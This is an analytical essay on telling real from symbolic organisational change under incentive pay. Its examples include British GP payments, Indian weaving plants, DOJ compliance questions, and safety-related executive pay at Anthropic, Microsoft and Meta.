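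Researchers couldn't tell which argument is right by checking companies a year after their promises, because little action by then is consistent with both. They would need to follow companies for several years and compare them with similar companies that faced the same demands but promised nothing. If promises commit organisations to act, the companies that made them should eventually do more than the others, and employees and critics should cite the promises when they argue for money or decisions. If promises relieve pressure, shareholder proposals, critical news stories and questions from regulators should decline soon after the announcement, and the companies that made promises should carry out fewer other reforms than those that didn't.

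As with ESG pay, companies that already planned to act may be more likely to make promises, so researchers would need an outside influence on which companies make them, like the ISS peer lists in Gantchev and colleagues' study. They would also have to measure pressure from outsiders and from employees separately. A promise might satisfy investors and also give the maintenance crew a stronger case for a larger budget, so both arguments could be partly right.

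### When doctors were no longer paid for an indicator

The Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid British family doctors since 2004 for meeting indicators of good care, such as testing or advising a given share of patients. NHS England (2018) describes the payments as a significant part of a practice's income. In 2014, partly to reduce bureaucracy, the NHS stopped paying for many of the indicators in England and moved almost a quarter of the scheme's money into payments based on patient numbers. Practices as a group therefore kept most of this income without having to meet the dropped indicators.

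*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 of the indicators that lost their payments and 6 that kept them. It used complete electronic records from 2010 to 2017 for 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. An interrupted time series analysis compared performance after the change with a projection of the earlier trend. Recorded performance fell on all 12 unpaid indicators in the first year, while the 6 paid indicators changed little. A general decline in care or record-keeping is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop.

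The fall ranged from 5.8 to 62.3 percentage points, according to Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors. The table gives three of the results.

| Indicator | How it enters the record | Fall in the first year, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | Staff have to record it | 62.3 | 59.0 to 65.6 |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | Automatically, with the test result | 12.1 | 10.6 to 13.6 |
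| Controlled cholesterol in patients with coronary heart disease | Automatically, with the test result | 10.7 | 7.8 to 13.6 |

Much of the fall in recorded lifestyle advice probably happened because doctors stopped recording advice they still gave. A doctor can tell a patient to exercise more without entering it in the computer, and had less reason to enter it once the payment ended. Some of the earlier entries may also have recorded only a very brief conversation. It's impossible to tell from the records how many patients stopped receiving useful advice. It could be anywhere from very few to most of those no longer recorded as receiving it.

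Missing laboratory results are harder to explain this way, because a test updates the record automatically. For every 1,000 patients with an underactive thyroid, about 121 fewer had a recorded test than expected from the earlier trend. Minchin and colleagues therefore conclude that removing the payments changed care as well as record-keeping. But if nearly all patients had been tested before, more than four in five would still be tested after a fall of this size.

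Some or even most of the 10.7-point fall in the cholesterol indicator could reflect fewer tests, with no change in anyone's cholesterol. Under the legal definition in *Information relating to indicators no longer in the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, a patient counts as controlled only if their latest reading is from the past 12 months and is no higher than 5 mmol/l, so a patient who misses the yearly test fails the indicator however low their cholesterol is. The results don't establish how much patients' health suffered, if it did.

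Performance didn't recover as practices got used to the new system. Three years after the change, all 12 indicators were still below the level the earlier trend implied. Nursing in Practice reports that the two health-advice indicators were down by 71.6 and 65.9 points, and clinical process indicators by 9.2 to 37.5 points.

Other withdrawals have had milder effects. When the same British scheme dropped eight indicators in 2006 and 2011, average performance stayed generally stable, but practices could still earn money from related indicators. For example, a practice that is paid for controlling patients' blood pressure has to keep measuring it, even if the measurement itself is unpaid. Paying people for years doesn't reliably turn the work into a habit. At 35 American health facilities, screening fell by about 3% a year for diabetic eye disease and 1.6% a year for cervical cancer after the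 payments ended, and began to rise again when they returned.

This creates a problem for an organisation that wants to replace an old metric. NHS England accepted in its review that designing metrics can narrow a scheme's focus and crowd out care that is harder to measure, which is a reason to retire some of them. It also recognised that removing indicators can lead to the loss of important activity and data. In Pulse Today, Mark Minchin advised anyone planning to remove payments to keep monitoring the quality of care. An organisation that monitors care after removing payments, perhaps to test whether a change has lasted, needs measures that don't depend on forms that people are no longer paid to complete.

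### Indian weaving plants nine years later

Unlike the British doctors, who changed what they did because they were paid to, Indian weaving firms in one experiment changed because of training and advice. Consultants spent several months helping a randomly chosen group of plants introduce standard management practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems. Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to see which practices the plants still used (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020).

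The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted with the consultants' help, but they still used considerably more of the practices than the comparison plants did. Because the researchers had assigned the help at random, this gap is good evidence that the consultants' work had a lasting effect. Without the comparison plants, the researchers would have seen a large decline and might have missed that effect.

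Many of the practices had also spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study, even after nine years. Owners could presumably tell their own managers to copy a practice, while a competitor would have had to learn about it and be convinced that it worked, much like the football makers in Sialkot.

The firms most often blamed the losses on managers leaving and directors lacking time. A director may find it easier to cite a lack of time than to admit that a practice seemed useless, but both explanations are plausible. If the person who calls meetings to discuss the defect records leaves, for example, the records may go unread until staff stop keeping them. Staff turnover ended practices that staff had really been using in the Indian plants, but in Tilcsik's agency it put into practice a policy that had been only for show. The effect seems to depend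 on whether the new people believe in the practice and know how to run it.

Change may also last longer when an organisation gets more support at the start. Bloom and colleagues suggest that small improvements prompted by a diagnosis may be less stable than large ones made with intensive help. If so, a consultant's report on leaks would probably have less lasting effect than several months of work with the planners and crews who repair them.

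The Indian results are counts of practices and the British results are counts of patients, so they aren't directly comparable. Many of the Indian practices may have survived because they were useful to the firm itself. An owner who knows how much yarn is in stock can avoid buying too much, whether or not a consultant is watching. British doctors had less use for a record of lifestyle advice once the NHS stopped paying for it. Repairing dangerous joints at a chemical plant falls in between, because supervisors benefit from fewer emergencies but rarely see the disaster that a repair prevented. If one manager runs the weekly meeting that ranks the repairs, the plant could lose the routine when that manager leaves, even if the bonus stays the same.

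## How can one tell real change from symbolic change?

Bonuses and work can change independently, as when a repair routine disappears while the bonus meant to support it stays the same, so an observer has to check each of the four links separately: the announcement, the scoring, the work and the goal. The early checks are the easiest because they mostly use documents that listed companies publish. The later ones reveal more but usually require access to the company, so an investor, an employee and a regulator can't all run the same tests.

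### Is the plan specific enough to check?

A usable plan defines the metric, sets the target and weight before the year begins, and names who supplies the figures and who decides the payout. If the company promises only to reward "progress on safety culture", nobody can show later that it failed to follow the plan.

The plan should also cover the people whose decisions affect the result. In Efing and colleagues' study of European executives, human resources chiefs were no more likely than chief executives to have workforce metrics. Technology chiefs often had fewer environmental metrics than their own chief executives, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The researchers suggest that companies may give the metrics to the executives the public notices most. A similar warning sign at the chemical plant would be a leak metric in the chief executive's bonus but not in the plant manager's.

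Shareholders of US companies can read the bonus plans for top executives, but usually only insiders can see a plant manager's. Even a precise plan doesn't prove that the organisation has changed, and a company may care about a goal that its plan omits. For example, Edible, the food company in Crilly and colleagues' study, acted on its social policy while tying almost no bonuses to it.

Companies' general statements are an even less reliable guide. *An empirical analysis of the climate ‘talk–walk’ hypothesis* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2022) compared what 725 sustainability reports said about climate with changes in greenhouse gas emissions over ten years. The results depended on the type of statement. Some commitments were genuine, but many were little more than greenwashing.

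### Does the score change anyone's pay?

Suppose a chief executive has target pay of $10 million a year, including an annual bonus of $2 million. Safety makes up 10% of the bonus, or $200,000. Past proxy statements show that the safety score has always been between 95% and 105%. The executive received $190,000 for safety in the worst year and $210,000 in the best, a difference of $20,000, or 0.2% of target pay.

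The same executive owns $50 million of the company's shares, so a 10% move in the share price changes the holding's value by $5 million, which is 250 times as much. The table shows how the safety part of the bonus would compare under other designs.

| Safety weight | Range of scores | Difference between best and worst year | Share-price move worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% to 105% | $20,000 | 0.04% |
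| 30% | 95% to 105% | $60,000 | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0% to 200% | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0% to 200% | $1.2 million | 2.4% |

Tripling the weight adds only $40,000 to the difference, while letting the scores vary over the full range adds $380,000. A board that announces a higher safety weight has changed little if the scores still cluster around 100%.

The same calculation applies within the bonus. If financial results have the other 90% of the weight and their scores range from 50% to 150%, they can change the bonus by up to $1.8 million. That is 90 times the effect of safety, although their weight is only nine times as large.

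A single safety decision rarely moves a share price by 10%, so it is better to base the comparison with shares on the estimated effect of a particular decision. If delaying a product for more safety work would lower the share price by 1%, the executive would lose $500,000 by delaying it, still 25 times the difference in pay between the best and worst safety scores. But shares can also give the executive a reason to be careful, if a disaster would be expensive for shareholders.

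Steady scores may also reflect steady performance. An observer can check this by comparing the scores with the underlying figures, if the company publishes them. A score that stays near 100% while serious injuries double is much stronger evidence of an empty metric than a steady score alone.

Another check is whether pay fell after a serious failure, and what made it fall. At Transocean the board's committee had to override the formula, and Australian bank boards hardly used their powers to cut bonuses. A cut after a famous disaster may show only that directors feared bad publicity. Cutting pay after a near miss that no outsider knew about as well would be stronger evidence, but usually only insiders and regulators could see this. It also matters whether the executive soon received a retention award or a larger share grant, which could replace the lost pay.

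A board's use of discretion is easiest to judge when the company publishes both the formula's result and the final payout. Suppose that over six years the formula gave safety scores of 40%, 60%, 90%, 110%, 120% and 150%, and the board raised the first three to 100% and left the others unchanged. The average payout would be 113% instead of 95%, and the executive would lose nothing in the bad years. Adjustments in both directions, for reasons the board had stated beforehand, would be more reassuring. However, even a strict formula can pay out every year if the board sets easy targets.

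### Has the work changed?

Pay documents can't show whether a change is real or symbolic. Employees, union representatives and inspectors are better placed to tell, and a board can send its own auditors. They can look at at least five things.

| What to look at | Sign of a real change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The repair budget survives a year of weak profits | The company can relabel existing spending as safety spending |
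| Staffing | Experienced people move into the jobs that rank and carry out repairs | New staff may only compile reports |
| Authority to stop work | Supervisors have stopped a unit despite objections from production managers | If nobody has stopped work, the plant may be safe or the staff may be afraid |
| Promotions | People who delayed production for safety reasons advance as quickly as their colleagues | With only a few promotions a year, a pattern may be due to chance |
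| Handling of bad news | Reports reach someone with the power to act, and repairs follow | A rise in reports may reflect more faults or more honesty |

The authority to stop work is especially informative because granting it on paper is free, but using it costs money. An auditor could ask for the last ten cases, what each one cost in lost production, and how the supervisor was rated at the next appraisal. If there are no cases, the plant may be safe, or people may be afraid to speak up. To help tell which, the auditor can search the gas-detector records for times when readings passed the safety limit and see how long the unit kept running.

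Reports of problems need a similar cross-check. Suppose reported near misses rise from 40 to 90 in a year, while serious injuries and emergency shutdowns stay the same. Staff have most likely become more willing to report. If serious injuries rise as well, the plant may be getting more dangerous.

Records kept for other purposes are a useful check because people have little reason to falsify them for the bonus. If the repair log lists 60 replaced gaskets but the storeroom issued only 35, someone has probably recorded repairs that never happened. A burst of repairs each December, just before the company calculates bonuses, also suggests that the routine has not changed for the rest of the year.

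### Does a measure outside the bonus move too?

The last link needs a measure of the goal that doesn't affect anyone's pay. In English hospitals, a patient survey provided a check on reported waiting times, and death rates provided one on patients' health. At the chemical plant, the measure could be the thickness of tank walls or the amount of gas detected at the fence. Someone who gains nothing from a good result should collect the figures. The measure should also be close to the danger the company wants to reduce, or a good result will be as misleading as a low injury rate at an oil refinery.

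Regulators and neighbours can sometimes take such measurements themselves. Investors mostly can't get them unless the law requires the company to publish them, as with emissions from some chemical plants. A board that finds a good independent measure may be tempted to tie bonuses to it. If it does, it will need another independent measure, because managers will then have a reason to improve that number too.

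An independent measure can also move by chance. The chemical plant had 12 leaks last year, and the board set a target of 10. If leaks occur independently and the average stays at 12 a year, the manager will still meet the target in about 35% of years without any improvement. If the company has ten such plants, the chance that their total falls from an average of 120 to 100 or fewer is under 4%. Combining plants or years makes luck a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other causes that affect all the plants, such as weak demand.

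### Research designs that can show cause and effect

These tests can show that scores, work and results changed together at one company, but not that the bonus caused the change. A new plant manager or a stricter regulator might have had the same effect. To tell whether the bonus was responsible, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it.

Researchers follow companies that adopt a plan in different years (staggered adoption) and compare them with similar companies that haven't adopted it, much as Propper and colleagues compared English waiting lists with Scottish ones. A single event, such as a recession, is less likely to explain a change that follows each company's own adoption date.

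*Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026) compares companies that pledged to reach net zero emissions by a distant date with companies that did not, before and after the pledges. It reports little evidence of large or immediate effects on emissions or climate management in the years just after adoption, though smaller or slower effects remain possible. There was reason to expect an early effect, because psychologists have found that difficult but attainable goals can improve performance by directing attention and effort, and a distant target may lead a company to set nearer ones.

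As with ESG pay, the weakness is that companies choose whether and when to adopt. A company may add a safety bonus because it has already decided to replace its old equipment, and the bonus will get credit for the new equipment's effect on safety. This can happen even if the two groups had similar trends beforehand.

Researchers can also look at what happens when an incentive payment ends, as the British study of family doctors did. A drop in measured performance may only mean that people have stopped recording their work. If performance holds steady, the payment may never have mattered, or it may have created a lasting habit.

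Organisations seldom withdraw incentives at random, so a withdrawal is rarely a clean test of whether the incentive worked. American boards recently removed diversity metrics from bonus plans under political and legal pressure, and the same pressure may also have led companies to cut their diversity programmes. A later fall in diversity would therefore not show that the bonuses had worked.

An unannounced visit shows how people work when they haven't prepared for an inspector. Suppose inspectors at a plant find 95% of safety valves working on announced visits and 70% on unannounced ones. The difference of 25 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the plant does for show.

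That difference alone does not show the effect of a bonus. To measure the effect, a company could choose at random which plants get the bonus and then inspect all of them without warning. The visits have to come at random times, because managers can learn to expect an inspector every spring. Even then, staff quickly hear that an inspector has arrived, and frequent visits may themselves change behaviour. Inspectors also can't see many important routines on an ordinary day, such as how a supervisor reacts when a repair would halt production.

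Researchers can **observe work directly** by sitting in the control room or attending the meetings where managers rank repairs. This is the only one of the four designs that shows how a decision was made, including what people said before they wrote anything down. Tim Hallett spent two years in an American school and saw conflicts that test scores would have missed. But people may behave better in front of a researcher, companies decide whom to let in, and a researcher can study only a few sites in such depth.

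Technology can make observation cheaper but also narrower. According to the World Bank's *The unbearable lightness of promises*, a project in Punjab introduced mobile apps to verify that teachers were at school during working hours, and attendance rose from 70% to a peak of 94%. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the apps. The apps also verify only that teachers are present, not whether they are teaching.

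Researchers can also combine methods, as the football experiment in Sialkot combined random assignment with a direct check on use of the die.

### The questions US prosecutors ask

Prosecutors have a practical reason to tell real change from symbolic change. Lawyers for a company under criminal investigation often point to its compliance programme (the policies, training, reporting channels and checks it uses to keep employees within the law). The US Department of Justice has published guidance on judging these programmes since 2017, according to *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024).

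Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors consider whether the programme was effective at the time of the offence and whether it is effective when they decide on charges. The answers can affect whether they prosecute, how large the fine is and whether the company has to accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors ask three main questions:

1. Is the programme well designed?
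2. Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and authority?
3. Does it work in practice?

The department intends the second question to expose what it calls a "paper program". Prosecutors may ask whether the company has ever refused the compliance staff's requests for resources, and why. They may also ask for examples of deals that the company stopped or changed because of compliance concerns. They can compare the technology the company uses to find business opportunities with what it uses to detect risks. They ask whether anyone has used the company's hotline, if it has one, and whether the company has tested it by following a report from start to finish.

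The Department of Justice added questions on pay in 2023, and several of them go well beyond the wording of a bonus plan:

- Can employees meet their commercial targets while obeying the law?
- Has the company denied anyone a promotion or bonus, or taken back pay, for ethical reasons?
- What percentage of the pay of executives who did wrong has it cancelled or recovered?
- How much pay has in fact gone up or down because of compliance?
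- Who decides the pay of the people who investigate misconduct?

The question about commercial targets would have been worth asking at Wells Fargo before 2016. Asking what pay has actually changed is the same test as looking at the spread of scores.

The guidance also sensibly doesn't treat an offence as proof by itself that the programme was ineffective. If the programme caught the offence in time for the company to correct and report it, prosecutors should treat this as a strong sign that the programme was working. A board could judge a safety programme the same way after a leak that operators found and stopped early.

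The guidance has limits as a general test of symbolic change. The department says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula, so two prosecutors could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Prosecutors also examine companies already under suspicion, which have a strong reason to improve their programmes before the decision on charges. Finally, the guidance concerns breaking the law, but a plant can comply with every regulation and still be dangerous.

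The department has also tried to change companies' pay plans directly. In March 2023 its Criminal Division began a three-year pilot programme that required every company settling a case with the division to include compliance in its pay and bonus system. Companies could also reduce their fines by a dollar for each dollar they withheld or recovered from employees responsible for misconduct. A company that tried in good faith to recover money and failed could still receive credit for up to 25% of the amount it had sought.

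Halfway through the pilot, 16 companies had agreed to the pay requirement and three had received fine reductions, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note*. All three (the chemical company Albemarle, the software company SAP and TD Bank) had withheld future bonuses but had not recovered money already paid. Companies told the department that recovering pay can cost more in litigation than it brings in. This supports deferring bonuses, as Australia's regulator now requires, rather than relying on recovering them after they are paid.

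The Department of Justice called the early results positive, but its evidence mostly shows that companies adopted the changes. The 16 companies had to change their pay plans as a condition of settling, so their number shows little about commitment. The department does report that one company saw more internal reports of possible problems after it began to consider compliance and the reporting of misconduct in annual reviews. But that company ran a messaging campaign at the same time, and the department doesn't say how many of the additional reports were justified.

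Another company, which hadn't yet settled a case, stopped rewarding its commercial team for winning contracts and tied incentive pay to ethics training and an annual integrity review. Ending the rewards for contracts may matter more because it removed a reason to pay bribes, while employees can complete a training course without changing their behaviour.

Enforcement policy has since shifted towards rewarding companies that report their own misconduct. National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026) describes a department-wide policy of March 2026 that offers such companies a clearer route to avoiding prosecution if they also cooperate and correct the problem. In the same month, the lawyers Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar still relied on the 2024 questions to advise companies on managing the risks of AI (*AI and Corporate Compliance*, 2026).

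On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop or use AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". An official who co-chairs its task force urged companies to limit what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are authorised to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that companies should be ready to explain to prosecutors what their AI may do and how managers learn of and respond to incidents.

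The memo applies the idea of a paper programme to software. As Smalley quotes it, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves establish that a programme is effective. But the memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular test or record, so a company that never comes under criminal investigation may never have to answer its questions.

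### Intent, effort and results

Researchers often mean different things by "symbolic" and "substantive". *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a systematic review of research on environmental management, found three main ways of distinguishing them. Some studies look at why a company acts on climate change, others at how deeply it changes its operations, and others at whether its environmental performance improves.

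A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a chemical company sincerely wants to prevent leaks and doubles its maintenance crew, but the crew works on the wrong joints and the danger stays the same. Its action is substantive by intent and effort but symbolic by results. A competitor that wants only to please its insurers might hire the same number of people, assign them to joints that matter more and halve the danger. At a third company, which does nothing, leaks might fall because the plant is half idle. In a study that measured only results, this would count as substantive action.

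Effort and results correspond roughly to the last two of the four links, work and goal. The scheme doesn't treat scoring separately, probably because the review concerns climate pledges, many of which don't affect anyone's pay. Bonuses need a separate test for scoring, because a company can change its work without rewarding the change, or pay bonuses for a result even though its work stayed the same.

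Intent is the hardest of the three to observe. Board minutes and internal emails may reveal it, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Interviews by Crilly and colleagues suggest that managers may also disagree about why their company adopted a policy. Intent matters mainly for choosing a remedy, so an observer who only wants to know whether the plant is safer can ignore it.

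Because studies differ in which of the three definitions they use, their rates of symbolic adoption aren't comparable. Westphal and Zajac's figure of 52% counts incentive plans with no awards, whereas Coen and colleagues judged climate statements by what happened to emissions. By that standard, some incentive plans that did make awards might also count as symbolic, if the awards never improved the results they were meant to reward.

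## What do AI companies measure and pay for on safety?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on which dangers they test for, but much less about whether the results affect anyone's pay. The best recent information on pay comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first developer of the most advanced AI systems to go public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Press accounts of its prospectus describe executives' salaries and shares in detail but mention no measure of safety.

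### Executive pay at Anthropic

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus covering its business, risks and executive pay. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Financial Express (2026) reports the following 2025 pay for Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president; and Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer.

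| Part of pay | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Share units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | None |
| Share options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | None |
| Other, mainly security and a share buyback for the Amodeis | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

The parts add up to the totals, apart from rounding, so none of the three seems to have received an annual cash bonus. There was therefore no bonus formula that could have included safety.

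The share units vest over time. One twelfth of the 2025 award was due to vest in February 2026 and the rest in quarterly instalments, but only once the registration of the share sale took effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* calls a similar condition on the 2026 awards "performance-based". The condition was that the company go public, so counting such awards as performance pay would be misleading.

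In 2026, Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis about 2.9 million more share units, worth roughly $240 million at the offering price, and raised their salaries to $1.38 million. NDTV Profit reports that the company says such equity is meant to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Zajac and Westphal found the same two arguments in proxy statements decades earlier.

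The company can recover pay after a financial restatement, a correction to its published accounts. As Financial Express describes the policy, harm caused by an AI system would not trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong. The severance terms could also protect an executive after a safety failure. If the board dismissed one of the Amodeis without "cause", a term that contracts usually reserve for serious misconduct, he or she would receive 24 months' salary and 12 more months of vesting.

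Safety may still play a part in executives' pay. A newspaper summary can leave out a minor factor, and directors may consider safety when they decide how many shares to grant. But an outsider could not tell whether it mattered without knowing how the directors judged safety and how much it changed the grant.

### What a change in the share price is worth

At the end of 2025, Dario Amodei held 1,717,000 unvested share units, worth about $30.3 million at the company's valuation of $17.66 a share. A 10% change in the share price would have changed their value by about $3 million.

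That is a small part of what he has at stake. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in its public offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amodei's holding at 1.3% of the company and, using calculations by Forbes, his net worth at $19.8 billion at that price. A 10% change in the share price would change his wealth by nearly $2 billion. The shares closed 17.1% above the offering price on the first day of trading, a gain of more than $3 billion for him.

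Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. Even if Amodei cared only about the fifth he keeps, a 10% change in the share price would be worth about $400 million to him. The founders may also care about the value of the equity they give away, because a higher share price means more money for causes they have chosen.

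If the board gave Amodei a target bonus equal to his $1.38 million salary and based 20% of it on safety, meeting the safety target would earn him $276,000. His whole stake would gain that much if the share price rose by about a tenth of a cent, and the fifth he keeps would gain that much if the price rose by just over half a cent.

Amodei won't necessarily put the share price first. His stake also gives him a reason to avoid an expensive disaster, as Transocean executives' shares gave them. And a few million dollars more or less may not much influence someone who has billions. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its offering, Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. This is some evidence that he isn't simply maximising the share price, although an industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic much less than slowing down alone.

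Pay may matter more further down the company, where engineers and managers decide how long to test a model and whether to report a problem. Much less is public about their pay. Anthropic is preparing a new share plan for employees, and a second plan will let them spend up to 15% of their pay on its shares at a 15% discount. They too will therefore gain when the share price rises. The plans don't show whether an engineer who delays a release for more testing gets a worse appraisal.

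### Who could add a safety metric

Anthropic's unusual structure gives outside investors little influence over its decisions on pay. Seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are supposed to be independent, with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

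In the companies that Gantchev and colleagues studied, boards tended to add metrics after shareholders had voted against the pay plan. Anthropic's founders can outvote the other shareholders, so that kind of pressure is weak there. But its board can accept a lower share price for the sake of safety more easily than most boards. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that the company warns investors its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests.

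Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A different committee sets executives' pay, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all of that committee's members are independent directors. The safety committee's findings will affect pay only if the pay committee receives them and acts on them.

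Anthropic might also not need a safety bonus, much as the food company Edible carried out its social policy almost without one. A trust that can remove directors may influence a chief executive more than a bonus worth a fraction of a cent on the share price. But there is so far no public case of the trust removing a director because of a safety decision.

### OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

The other large developers are harder to compare because some are private and some are small parts of larger groups.

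OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. The Paypers reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders won't have the standard pay tables that listed companies provide.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, received $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. The Straits Times reports that he received $213.9 million by another official measure, "compensation actually paid". That measure includes changes in the value of shares that haven't vested, so most of the gap comes from the share price. Alphabet's business extends far beyond AI, and these totals don't show how Google pays the people in charge of its AI models.

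Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in 2025 but has promised him restricted shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. The Mars condition shows that a board can make a very large award depend on something other than finance. A board could also make shares vest only if the company passed an independent safety test.

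In 2026 Meta gave senior executives share options that become valuable if its share price rises far enough. Like Anthropic's shares, these options reward their holders for taking care over safety only where investors would otherwise value the company less.

### Microsoft's security bonus

The closest precedent at a large technology company is Microsoft's decision to tie senior leaders' pay to computer security. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, reported in April 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. The following month, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones.

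Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that, from July, security would determine one third of the individual performance element of each senior leader's bonus. If that element made up 30% of the bonus, for example, security would determine only 10% of the bonus. The annual bonus is itself a small part of these executives' pay.

The clearest effect on pay came before the new rule applied. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mainly because of share awards, and reached $96.5 million the year after. The $5.5 million reduction was about 7% of his 2024 pay. As at Transocean, the failure affected the bonus only because someone overrode the formula.

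Microsoft's work shows better signs of change. The company made security part of every employee's performance review, and in April 2025 it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had worked full time on security for 11 months. But Microsoft announced the bonus, the reviews and the engineering programme at around the same time, under pressure from the government and its customers, so the bonus may have caused much of the work or almost none of it.

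The results are even harder to judge. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server software that an earlier patch hadn't fully fixed. A company with so much old software will have serious flaws for years, so one episode doesn't show that the security programme failed. A better test would be whether Microsoft now finds and repairs comparable flaws faster than it did before 2024, as measured by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

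### Facebook's bonus for progress on social issues

Facebook (now Meta) changed its bonus criteria in early 2019, after scandals over election interference and users' data. Part of every employee's bonus depended on a company-wide score, which had previously been based on growth, usage and product quality. The new criteria included making progress on the major social issues facing the internet and the company, building useful products, supporting businesses and communicating more openly.

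This bonus covered far more people than Microsoft's plan for its senior leaders, but it was much vaguer. Facebook's directors decided the company score by judgement, without fixed weights for the criteria, so an employee couldn't work out how much of the bonus came from progress on social issues. A score shared by tens of thousands of people also gives each of them very little reason to change what they do. An engineer whose own appraisal depended on how much time people spent on the site could still gain by increasing it, even if that made a social problem worse.

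Two later events suggest the change didn't solve the problems it was meant to solve. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal documents in which Facebook's researchers described harm to teenagers and others. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Some of the conduct at issue may predate 2019, and the company might have done worse without the new criteria. Nobody can tell whether the criteria helped, because Facebook didn't publish a measure of social harm that outsiders could follow from year to year.

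About 2% of the US public companies whose bonus plans researchers have reviewed now use an AI metric. Most of these metrics reward adoption, as Shoosmiths did with its bonus for a million prompts. Adoption metrics encourage staff to use AI more, but don't by themselves give them a reason to check whether they are using it safely.

### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

Outsiders have scrutinised AI companies' safety promises more than how they pay people. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, such as testing their systems before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls.

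Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed scoring guide for the commitments and used it to score what 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was little more than half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of them scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

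These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but said nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, would score zero. A company with good public relations could score well for measures that don't work. The low average is weak evidence that the companies broke their promises, but strong evidence that outsiders couldn't check whether they had kept them. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, this lack of outside checking is what allows an organisation to keep a policy for show.

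### What product managers say about incentives

For *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in similar jobs around the world. A product manager decides what a product should do and coordinates the people who build it. Many of the companies involved had publicly committed to using AI responsibly.

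Most respondents were unsure what responsible use meant in practice, and many assumed that some other team was dealing with it. They also reported a lack of clear incentives and guidance. Support from senior managers helped when ethical commitments conflicted with profit. Even without that support, some product managers took small steps that needed no permission, such as an extra check of a system's output or stricter handling of data.

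This resembles what Crilly and colleagues called muddling through. Nobody in particular was faking compliance, but people couldn't tell from the policy what to do on an ordinary working day, and they gained little by finding out. The small steps show that some responsible work happens without a bonus. But although a manager can add a check without asking anyone, delaying a profitable product usually requires approval from someone whose own targets depend on its release.

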